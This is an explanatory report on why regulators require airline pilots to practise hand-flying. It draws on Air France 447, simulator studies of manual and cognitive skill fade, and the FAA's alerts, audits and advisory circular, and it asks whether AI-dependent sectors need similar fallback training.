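# Mandatory manual-flying practice for airline pilots, and whether sectors that depend on AI could have an equivalent

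## Why must airline pilots still be able to fly by hand?

Airline pilots fly mostly on autopilot. A modern airliner can follow a programmed route from just after take-off until it lands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has estimated that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Regulators still require pilots to show, at fixed intervals, that they can fly without automation. Pilots practise set manoeuvres by hand, usually in a simulator, then fly them before an examiner, and they must pass to keep flying.

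In many other jobs, too, software now does the routine part while a person stands by, and AI is making this arrangement more common. Whether those people should also have to prove they could do the work themselves depends partly on why aviation requires pilots to prove it.

### What the automation does

The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a chosen heading and altitude, or to follow a route the pilots have loaded into the navigation computer. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, controls speed by setting engine power. Together these two systems make up autoflight. The flight director only displays the pitch and bank the computer has calculated for the planned path. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigators, the BEA, describes the Airbus A330's version as two bars on the pilot's main screen, a vertical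 one for bank and a horizontal one for pitch. When they form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the calculated path.

Following the flight director's bars by hand counts as manual flying, but the computer still calculates how far to pitch and bank, so the pilot gets only part of the practice.

Auditors at the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General distinguished four levels:

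| Level | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autoflight | On | On | Program the flight beforehand and monitor it |
| Tactical autoflight | On | On | Direct changes of heading, speed and altitude from a control panel |
| Manual | Off | On | Steer by hand, following the flight director |
| Full manual | Off | Off | Steer and set power by hand, without the flight director |

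Crews use the "manual" level mainly for take-off, the initial climb and landing. They would turn off all the automation to avoid another aircraft or to recover from a stall, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

Pilots can switch these systems on and off separately, so the levels overlap. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, lists five combinations for pilots to practise. In one, the flight director is off but the autothrottle is still on; in another, the autopilot steers while the pilot works the thrust levers. Raw-data flying is the most demanding case, because the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director are all off and the pilot must work out each correction from the basic instruments. The FAA counts any flying in which the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw or thrust as manual, so two pilots who log the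 same number of manual hours may have practised quite different things.

Most crews hand-fly only the take-off and the landing. The FAA does not require them to use automation for the rest of the flight, and one official told the auditors that such a rule would be unrealistic because aircraft differ so much in what they can do. But automation saves fuel and reduces pilots' workload. Above 29,000 feet, aviation authorities have halved the minimum vertical spacing between aircraft to 1,000 feet, and airlines require crews to use the autopilot to maintain it. Lower down, airports have moved to precise satellite-guided routes. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 of these automated procedures by the time of the audit, and the auditors expected the chances to hand-fly to shrink further. Long-haul pilots get even fewer chances, because a larger crew shares one take-off and one landing. The FAA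 bars pilots from engaging the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless it has approved a lower height, but this ensures hand-flying only in the first moments of a flight.

### Bainbridge's argument

The general problem is older than the satellite routes. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it for process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from the flight deck.

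Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support. Broadly, the operator must monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge held that the physical skills needed to take over manually deteriorate without use, beginning with the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. An experienced operator changes a setting with few movements, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. He also cannot easily tell whether the swings on his instruments come from a fault in the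 plant or from his own poor control, and every correction adds to his workload. Because operators take over manually only when something has probably gone wrong, they need more skill than usual at that point, and less distraction.

Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practical exercises would mostly not stick. An operator who has been controlling a process has a mental picture of its current state. This picture takes time to build, so someone who has to take over in seconds doesn't have it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

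Monitoring is also unreliable. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's argument depends mainly on the claim that people lose skills they stop practicing. She cited no measurement to support it, and researchers have since tested it on airline pilots. Her prediction about later generations does not depend on this claim. She wrote that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would never have had those skills.

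Her remedies are close to what aviation does. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. At one automated plant she knew of, staff already switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. If managers found her suggestion absurd, they would have to provide simulators, which need to be highly realistic where fast reactions matter. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training had to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She added that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on training.

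### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. About three and a half hours later the captain went to rest, as was normal on a long flight, and left two co-pilots in charge. The A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, with autopilot and autothrust engaged.

An A330 calculates its airspeed from air pressure at three Pitot probes, small tubes on the fuselage. At 2:10:05 UTC, the measured speeds stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The reading on the left-hand screen fell from about 275 knots to 60. The automation needs consistent speeds, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the autothrust, leaving engine power locked slightly too low for level flight. The flight controls also reverted to a back-up mode, without the normal protection that keeps the wing from reaching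 a stalling angle whatever the pilot does with the stick.

Very little had broken. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 at most. In the back-up mode, an A330 roughly holds its vertical flight path on its own, and the pilot needs only moderate control movements to keep the wings level. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to make sure the autopilot, autothrust and flight director were off, set the pitch and power given in a table, and then work out which speed source was faulty.

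The co-pilot at the controls reacted differently. The aircraft had rolled 8.4 degrees to the right within two seconds, and he responded by moving the stick from side to side, almost from stop to stop, which kept the aircraft rolling. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, compared with about 2.5 degrees in the cruise. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but never enough to stop the climb.

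The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot flying selected full power and kept pulling the nose up. Near 38,000 feet the aircraft became too slow to keep climbing and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the wing was at an angle of more than 40 degrees to the oncoming air and the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots ever identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

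Bainbridge's paper fits parts of this accident well. The accident involved the oscillation typical of a novice, and a captain who returned without a running picture of events and could not build one in time. But the evidence suggests that the co-pilots mostly lacked a skill nobody had taught them, rather than one they had once held and lost (skill fade). The BEA found that they had never trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure at that height. They had met stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. All three pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the simulator during the previous year or so, but without the burst of failure messages that filled the screen over the Atlantic.

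Routine flying would not have given the pilots this practice either. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. His colleague had 6,547 hours in total, and had flown the outbound leg to Rio partly because he needed a recent landing to keep his ratings valid. When crews do not hand-fly in the cruise at all, their flight hours are a poor measure of how much they have practised flying by hand.

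Cockpit design also contributed heavily to the outcome. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed measurements disagreed. The flight director's bars vanished and then reappeared, and by the time the stall warning sounded they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The investigators thought it likely that the pilot tried to follow them, which would mean that the computer was still partly guiding his manual flying at that point. The stall warning depended on valid speed readings. Deep in the stall, the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, so it started again when the pilot lowered the nose.

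Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre either, and most of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This is evidence against blaming the accident entirely on two weak pilots. The BEA blamed a safety model that assumed any crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. It recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require regular practice in manual stall recovery, including at high altitude.

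### Alerts, circulars and regulations

Accident investigators can only recommend changes. What an airline must do depends on the type of document the regulator issues, and in the United States the requirements differ greatly from one type to another.

The FAA uses safety alerts to draw airlines' attention to hazards and suggest responses, which airlines are not required to adopt. In January 2013, it issued one encouraging airlines to give pilots more chances to fly manually, both in training and in line operations (ordinary passenger or cargo flights).

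An advisory circular is longer and more closely tied to the law, because it sets out one way of meeting an existing regulation. An airline that follows it can expect the FAA to accept the result, but may also propose another way, which the agency will consider. The FAA states on the front of its 2022 circular that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law". Further in, the FAA writes that pilots must have the proficiency to fly manually at any time, even for an entire flight, but any legal force behind that duty has to come from the regulations. The circular also advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and this advice is not binding either.

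The FAA published a new training rule in November 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The rule requires American airline pilots to train in, among other things, flying manually after losing reliable airspeed readings, the situation the crew of Air France 447 faced.

### Fallback competence

These rules try to preserve fallback competence, the ability of a person or team to do a task to an acceptable standard when the automation that normally does it is unavailable or cannot be trusted. Both problems occurred on Air France 447, where the autopilot was unavailable and the flight director was displaying misleading guidance. The team's competence mattered as well as each pilot's, since one co-pilot had seen the climb while the other was flying.

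Some work doesn't require people to keep practising manual skills. Bainbridge thought the obvious answer was to shut a process down automatically if stopping it was simple and cheap, and an office that can wait a day for its software to come back may need nothing more. An aircraft in the air was her example of a process that somebody has to stabilise instead. The question for other sectors, including those now handing tasks to AI, is which of their tasks are like flying an aircraft, and whether any authority could specify what people must still be able to do unaided and test them on it.

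## Which flying skills fade when the autopilot does the work?

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their fine control of a process and their working knowledge of it. Researchers who test pilots treat these as separate skills. Motor, or hand-eye, skills consist of scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Cognitive skills include working out where the aircraft is, what the procedure requires next and whether an instrument is faulty.

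In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had held up surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, saw this pattern reflected in American rules on recent experience. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

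A four-month break from flying may be a poor model for airline pilots, who fly hundreds of hours a year while automation does most of the handling and navigation.

### Scores below the licence standard

Michael Gillen, an Airbus captain at a large American airline, tested whether working pilots still met the standard for the airline transport pilot certificate, the licence that airline captains hold. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, used 30 pilots from American airlines who were going through recurrent training. They flew five manoeuvres in a simulator on raw data and without a briefing:

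- a take-off
- an engine failure at the speed beyond which the pilot must continue the take-off
- a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped circuit that aircraft fly while waiting for clearance
- an approach along the instrument landing system (ILS), whose localizer and glide slope beams mark the path to the runway, sideways and vertically
- a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away

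An FAA-certified check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 meant the pilot met the certificate standard, a 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant large deviations lasting more than ten seconds. The average grade was below 4 on all five manoeuvres, ranging from 3.2 for take-offs to under 2.4 for holding patterns.

The pilots had expected to do better. All 30 agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a take-off, engine failure, approach and missed approach on raw data alone. More than three-quarters said they often practised basic instrument skills. About the same proportion thought those skills had declined over time, but they underestimated the decline.

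Gillen had no earlier scores for these pilots, so he could not measure how much skill they had lost. They had all met the standard once, but in licence tests they knew what to expect and could practise for it. Part of the gap may therefore exist because Gillen's pilots were not briefed beforehand. The manoeuvres he tested also mix motor and cognitive skills. Pilots fly every take-off by hand, and it requires little navigation. A holding pattern flown on raw data, without a map, requires the pilot to work out the aircraft's position and the timing of each turn, and airline pilots almost never fly one. Either the mental work or the lack of practice could explain the low grade for holding.

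### What 747 pilots kept and lost

Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues tested hand control and cognitive skills separately. Their volunteers were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flight hours. The pilots flew a simulator into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A second pilot, working for the researchers, did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

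To test hand control, the researchers compared full autoflight, manual flying with the flight director and autothrottle on, and raw-data flying. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

The pilots mostly coped on raw data. During the arrival they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. On the approach, the localizer needle reached the end of its scale once in 16 flights and the glide slope needle twice, and each time the pilot noticed quickly and broke off the approach. The missed approach, a busy phase in which power, pitch and course all change, went worse. On raw data the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 when they had the flight director and autothrottle. (One sentence in the paper reverses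 these two conditions, but its table of results gives them in this order.)

The pilots made few serious errors, so the researchers judged their hand-eye skills rusty but largely intact, even though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes turned off all the automation to keep in practice. On the arrival, pilots made more speed errors with the flight director and autothrottle on (11 of 48) than on raw data (7 of 48). The difference was not statistically significant, but Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots misunderstood how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off.

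The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and draws the aircraft's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate with charts and ground radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. Nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend. Seven misplaced the point at which they should have abandoned the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

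The pilots also had trouble diagnosing instrument failures. The researchers disabled the system that warns of such failures, then introduced three faults. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When the heading indicator was skewed, only nine worked out the cause.

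In the last test every airspeed reading was wrong, a fault similar to the one on Air France 447, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Eight pilots had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, and the other eight had between four and 13. Most of the second group had lowered the nose at the first warning, so poor handling is unlikely to be the main reason the warnings kept coming back.

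Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time under full autoflight and about 7 percent when flying on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation between pilots) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers inferred that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots and one round of testing. The same correlation would appear if weaker navigators found it harder to stay engaged.

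### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

Pilots' hand control was worse in a much larger experiment, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 pilots from one European airline. It compared short-haul crews on the Airbus A320 with long-haul crews on the larger A340. The airline's rostering department picked the pilots at random. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had warned in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014) that more skilled pilots tend to volunteer for such experiments.

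The four groups had very different careers behind them. These are the averages:

| Group | Pilots | Total flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings flown in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

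Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in a simulator. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autothrust still worked, but most pilots switched it off. The researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the two ILS beams in dots, the marks on the cockpit scale. Licensing rules allow a deviation of up to one dot.

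Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else. Recent practice mattered more than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. The researchers included both captains and first officers from each fleet, so they could separate the effect of recent practice from that of career length. They could not have done this by comparing only young short-haul pilots with older long-haul ones.

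*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, where the pilots were still in cloud and the tolerances were strictest, short-haul pilots typically strayed 0.12 to 0.15 dots from the localizer and long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. On the glide slope, the figures were 0.17 to 0.18 and 0.31 to 0.41. Long-haul pilots were roughly twice as far off, but the typical pilot was still well inside the limit.

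Long-haul pilots also moved the sidestick in pitch and roll at once for more of that stretch, about 46 percent compared with about 29 percent for short-haul pilots. Flight instructors advise against this on Airbus aircraft because it adds to the workload and makes it harder to see the effect of each correction. Bainbridge described out-of-practice operators overcorrecting in much the same way.

Some of this may come from the aircraft. Every long-haul pilot flew the A340 and every short-haul pilot the A320, so practice and aircraft type always varied together. The A340 is over four times as heavy as the A320 and less agile. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of practice and aircraft type on the stick movements. Practice is the more likely cause of the lost accuracy, because Ebbatson (2009), as summarised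 by Haslbeck and Kirchner, found that flying in the few weeks before a test influenced manual performance more than total career hours did.

Gillen, by contrast, found no significant difference between the 12 pilots in his sample who flew widebody aircraft and made few landings a month, and the 18 who flew narrowbody ones. He suggested that the widebody pilots' longer experience on older aircraft had made up for their fewer landings. With 30 pilots and a five-point scale, he could easily have missed a difference of a fraction of a dot.

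Averages also don't show how many pilots did badly. The 2014 paper compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably including some of the same people, on a similar approach. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed more than one dot from a beam, and all nine fell short of the licensing requirement.

### Why the results on hand control differ

Casner and colleagues described hand control as largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann wrote of erosion. Much of this difference comes from how they measured errors. Casner's team counted a course error on the approach only when the needle reached the end of its scale, usually two dots or more from the centre. A pilot one and a half dots off the beam would have exceeded Haslbeck and Hoermann's one-dot limit without counting as an error in Casner's study. Even by the looser standard, the 747 pilots in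 Casner's study made three such errors on 16 approaches. That gives no reason to think they flew more accurately than Haslbeck and Hoermann's A340 captains, about a quarter of whom went beyond one dot.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who landed 16 times a month with pilots who landed two or three times. All of Casner's pilots flew the 747, mostly a long-haul aircraft, and he had no well-practised group to compare them with. His team checked whether pilots who reported more recent practice made fewer errors, and found no link. But with 16 pilots, 14 of whom rarely or never practised on raw data, they had little chance of finding one. The paper reports that the pilots flew an average of 623 hours in the past year, but not how many landings they made, so their practice is hard to compare with that of the A340 crews.

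The difficulty of the task probably mattered too. The Munich pilots had gusts and low cloud, while Casner and colleagues mention no weather. The pilots in Casner's study struggled with speed in the missed approach, when they had the most to do at once. Part of that trouble probably came from losing the autothrottle, which would otherwise have held their speed, but it still suggests that rusty hand control shows up mainly when pilots are busy.

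The 747 pilots were volunteers, so they may have performed better than average, though nobody knows by how much. If so, a random sample might have done even worse on navigation and diagnosis.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Pilots who rarely land fly less accurately by hand, but most still fly an ordinary approach well enough. The navigation errors at Memphis were more serious, and nearly every pilot made them.

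### Time away from flying

The FAA has since paid for a study, carried out at the aerospace company Honeywell, of what pilots forget when they stop flying altogether. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of eight pilots. One group met the FAA's requirement for recent experience, another had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and the third had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in an A320 or a Boeing 737. Eleven of the 16 who had stopped flying took another test five months later.

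Pilots' knowledge of the automation faded most, particularly how the flight management computer interacts with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director. They remembered standard flight profiles and the terrain around Phoenix much better. Pilots who had been away for more than a year gathered information, combined it and made estimates slightly less often than the others. Prediction, planning and communication were less affected.

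Half the pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, and time away from flying made no difference. Gillen's pilots, working without a computer, had also done worst at holding. Regular flying apparently does little to maintain skill at a task that rarely comes up. The groups were small, with four pilots per aircraft type, and the researchers relied largely on analysing what pilots said as they worked. They also left the automation available, so the results are weak evidence of how the same pilots would have managed without it.

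### More hand-flying or more diagnosis?

If a regulator has limited simulator time to allocate, the evidence better supports adding navigation and diagnosis practice than adding hand-flying for all pilots. Nearly all of Casner's experienced volunteers made navigation errors. Seven of the 16 did not work out why the heading was wrong. Although 15 identified the false airspeed readings, eight of the 16 set off at least four stall warnings during that test. The case for extra hand-flying is strongest for long-haul crews. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommended training their manual skills or moving pilots between short-haul and long-haul flying more often.

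The main argument for giving hand-flying priority, which Gillen made, is that a pilot who has to concentrate on controlling the aircraft has less attention left for diagnosing faults. The long-haul pilots' heavy stick work is consistent with this. But none of these researchers tested whether pilots who fly better by hand also diagnose faults better.

Accident counts don't establish which skills fade either. In the training proposal *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), Leonidov, of the airline VietJet Air, identified 73 incidents and accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control in flight. He attributed 41 of them partly to a "manual skill factor", but this category includes late recognition of what the aircraft was doing as well as poor handling.

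The content of the practice matters as much as the amount. Casner and colleagues thought that following the flight director by hand probably does too little to keep up instrument scanning. A pilot who flies on raw data but leaves the map on still gets no practice at navigating. Flying on raw data with the map off would exercise both scanning and navigation, but with a much higher workload. Casner's team suggested that computer-based simulators might be enough for the cognitive skills, leaving the expensive full simulators free for handling. Rehearsing faults may not be enough, since the pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better at Memphis. The same problem affects how airlines test their pilots.

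Nobody has good data on how often pilots need to practise. Leonidov models skill with a forgetting curve, R(t) = R(0)·e^(−λt), where R(0) is the initial skill level, t the time without practice and λ the rate of forgetting, but he relies on a figure that its source doesn't support. He cites Casner and colleagues for a 30 percent decline in cognitive skills over four months. At that rate, a pilot would fall below his minimum acceptable level, 80 percent of initial skill, in about two and a half months. Casner's team did not measure a decline over time. Their 30 percent was the share of the variation in navigation errors associated with mind-wandering, and the four months came from the 1971 experiment. Pilots' own judgement is a poor substitute for data, because two studies, one by Gillen and one by Lubold and colleagues, found gaps between how pilots thought they had performed, or would perform,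 and how they did perform.

The reassuring result on hand control may also not last. All 16 of Casner's pilots had practised raw-data flying extensively in their early training, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold if airlines or flight schools cut back that training. Pilots who never mastered hand-flying would have much less skill to retain.

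## What did the FAA's 2013 guidance on manual flying change?

The FAA warned airlines about manual flying skills on 4 January 2013, before Casner's and Haslbeck's teams published their tests of airline pilots. The warning, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), is a Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) about a page long. Its one sentence of evidence cites a recent analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents that identified an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA did not name the analysis, or give the size of the increase or the years it covered.

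The rest is reasoning similar to Bainbridge's. Pilots who use autoflight continuously do not reinforce their manual skills, and the FAA thought they could become slower to recover an aircraft that had got into trouble. The FAA did not claim to have measured this decline, and it said autoflight had made flying safer and more precise.

The FAA asked airlines to:

- emphasise manual flying in both training and line operations
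- write or review policies so that pilots have appropriate opportunities to hand-fly, for example when workload is low, or outside the airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing
- make sure pilots know when to use the automation, such as when workload is high
- give long-haul pilots a chance to practise too
- cover all this in ground school, flight training and proficiency checks

Like all FAA safety alerts, this one was not binding, and its standard heading states that actions other than those recommended may work as well. The heading also cites airlines' statutory duty to provide the highest possible degree of safety, but the FAA set no deadline or minimum amount of hand-flying and did not require airlines to report back. An airline that reviewed its policy and left it unchanged would have done much of what the FAA asked.

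### The working group's findings

The unnamed analysis was probably the work of the Flight Deck Automation Working Group. An FAA rulemaking committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a body of government and industry representatives, had set up the group to update a 1996 FAA report that found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. The group published its own report on 5 September 2013, eight months after the alert, but the FAA evidently knew its concerns earlier. Auditors in the Inspector General's office at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, later wrote that the alert was largely a response to concerns raised by the group and by a 2011 committee on pilot training.

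According to the auditors' summary, the group found vulnerabilities in pilots' manual flying skills and in their awareness of speed and altitude, and it was concerned about their reliance on automation. It concluded that gaps in knowledge and skill had led to more manual handling errors. An FAA advisory committee later cited the group when it linked lack of practice to the loss of manual skills.

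These findings were based partly on real flights, unlike those of simulator studies. But a rise in handling errors doesn't by itself show that pilots' skills have faded. Pilots may never have learned the skill properly, as on Air France 447, or may have faced harder situations.

The group recommended that the FAA develop "standards/guidance" for maintaining manual skills, covering opportunities to practise, training and checking, and each airline's policy on when to use automation. That wording allowed either binding standards or advice. The FAA issued a binding rule on simulator training in November 2013, but has so far chosen advice for hand-flying on ordinary flights.

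### Asiana 214

In July 2013, six months after the alert, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that the crew did not properly understand the aircraft's automation, let the airspeed fall because they were not monitoring it adequately, and failed to break off the approach. The inspector general's auditors cited the crash as an example of how pilots who normally rely on automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or they switch to manual flying.

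More hand-flying would have addressed only part of this, because two of the failures concerned understanding and watching the automation, which the alert barely covered. Practice may still have helped, since Casner's pilots had less mind-wandering when they flew on raw data, but that evidence is indirect.

The alert was also addressed to American airlines, and Asiana is South Korean. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international aviation, each country sets its own pilot training rules, which must at least meet international standards. The FAA cannot impose stricter requirements on foreign airlines that fly to the United States, as the same inspector general's office explained in *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022). Even a binding version of the alert would therefore not have applied to Asiana's crews.

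### Nine airlines, two measurements

Two senior members of Congress asked the inspector general to examine how well the FAA oversaw pilots' training in using automation. Between March 2014 and November 2015, auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and the FAA offices that supervised them. The nine ranged from United to small charter operators.

The auditors could not establish how much pilots hand-flew because only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how often their pilots used the autopilot, and the FAA had no method of its own. Senior FAA officials had supplied the 90 percent estimate of automation use, but they told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis supported it. Three years later, the inspector general, Calvin Scovel, still cited the figure to a Senate subcommittee in *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System* (2019),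 with a footnote attributing it to the same officials.

The FAA had no measurements of manual flying from before or after the alert, so it could not know whether airlines had given their pilots more practice, and the auditors reported that it had not tried to find out.

Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. The auditors noted that this seemed to reflect the FAA's recommendation, which had mentioned periods of low workload as suitable for practice. But the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The airline could therefore nominally follow the alert while its pilots got almost no practice.

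Simulator training did not reliably make up the difference. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots should fly manually. One airline emphasised hand-flying for first officers, who usually have fewer flight hours than captains, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. The FAA had not told its inspectors how to judge whether pilots practised enough, so the inspectors had no basis for objecting to either approach.

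The auditors found similar gaps in monitoring, the job of watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. A 1994 NTSB study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 American airline accidents, yet only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring specifically. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for call-outs, the announcements pilots make when they have done or noticed something.

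Nine airlines are too few to give an industry-wide rate. If two of nine discouraged hand-flying, the share among all 81 could be anywhere from under a tenth to around a half. Random selection makes the sample fairer than one of volunteers. The more important finding, that the FAA had no way to measure manual practice, does not depend on the sample.

Counting hand-flown hours would not have settled the matter either. The auditors noted that 80 percent of Gillen's pilots said they typically hand-flew below 10,000 feet, yet their average grades for raw-data flying were below the licence standard. The pilots presumably did some of that hand-flying with the flight director on, and the FAA's alert did not mention the flight director.

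### The two recommendations

The auditors recommended that the FAA define metrics for pilot monitoring that airlines could use to train and evaluate their crews. They also recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough training opportunities to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual skills.

The FAA replied in December 2015. It declined to make metrics the basis of monitoring training, and promised instead to publish guidance by the end of January 2017 on a monitoring pilot's duties. It agreed with the second recommendation as written, but argued that the training rule of November 2013 already dealt with it by adding manoeuvres that pilots must fly by hand. It did not cite the alert in its reply.

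The auditors wanted metrics for monitoring and said the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra manoeuvres would be sufficient. They classed both recommendations as "open and unresolved" and asked for more information within 30 days.

In March 2019, Inspector General Scovel told the Senate subcommittee that the FAA had "taken steps to emphasize" manual flying and monitoring skills, as his office had recommended in 2016. Airlines had reached their deadline for complying with the training rule earlier that month. Scovel described the manoeuvres in the rule but did not mention a standard for judging whether pilots practise enough, which his office had asked for. His statement does not show that the FAA ever adopted one, and the FAA's later guidance on manual flying leaves airlines to decide how much practice is enough.

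### The advice gets more specific

In January 2014 the FAA set up a committee of people from across American aviation to advise it on airline training. A workgroup of the committee made recommendations on manual flying, which the FAA used for a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, in May 2017.

The first alert referred to "appropriate opportunities" for hand-flying, and the second described what an airline's policy should contain. The policy should permit and encourage pilots to hand-fly, at least periodically, the whole departure and arrival, and potentially the entire flight. The captain should decide case by case, after considering the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, the crew's experience and condition, and any fault in the aircraft. Airlines should also let pilots practise with different combinations of systems, including with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight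 director all off, so the FAA's advice now covered raw-data flying on passenger flights.

The FAA also told airlines to avoid sweeping rules, such as never hand-flying at night or always doing so in clear weather. Confining hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, as one airline did, would be hard to reconcile with this advice, although the airline remained free to keep its policy.

The third document, the advisory circular of November 2022, took much longer. The working group recommended new or revised circulars in September 2013, and the advisory committee began issuing its recommendations in 2015, but the FAA did not publish a draft for comment until February 2022. The United States described this process in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency.

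The FAA's circular went further than either alert in describing the harm that airlines' own policies can do. The FAA wrote that pilots may lose their manual skills if airlines require too much automation, and that airlines and pilots share responsibility for keeping those skills. It asked airlines for specific policies to give long-haul pilots regular time at the controls and to help pilots regain their skills after an absence. It said airlines should use test results, surveys of pilots and instructors, and recorded flight data to check whether their policies work. It also warned that familiar hand-flown exercises may not measure a pilot's real skill, which is a problem for proficiency checks.

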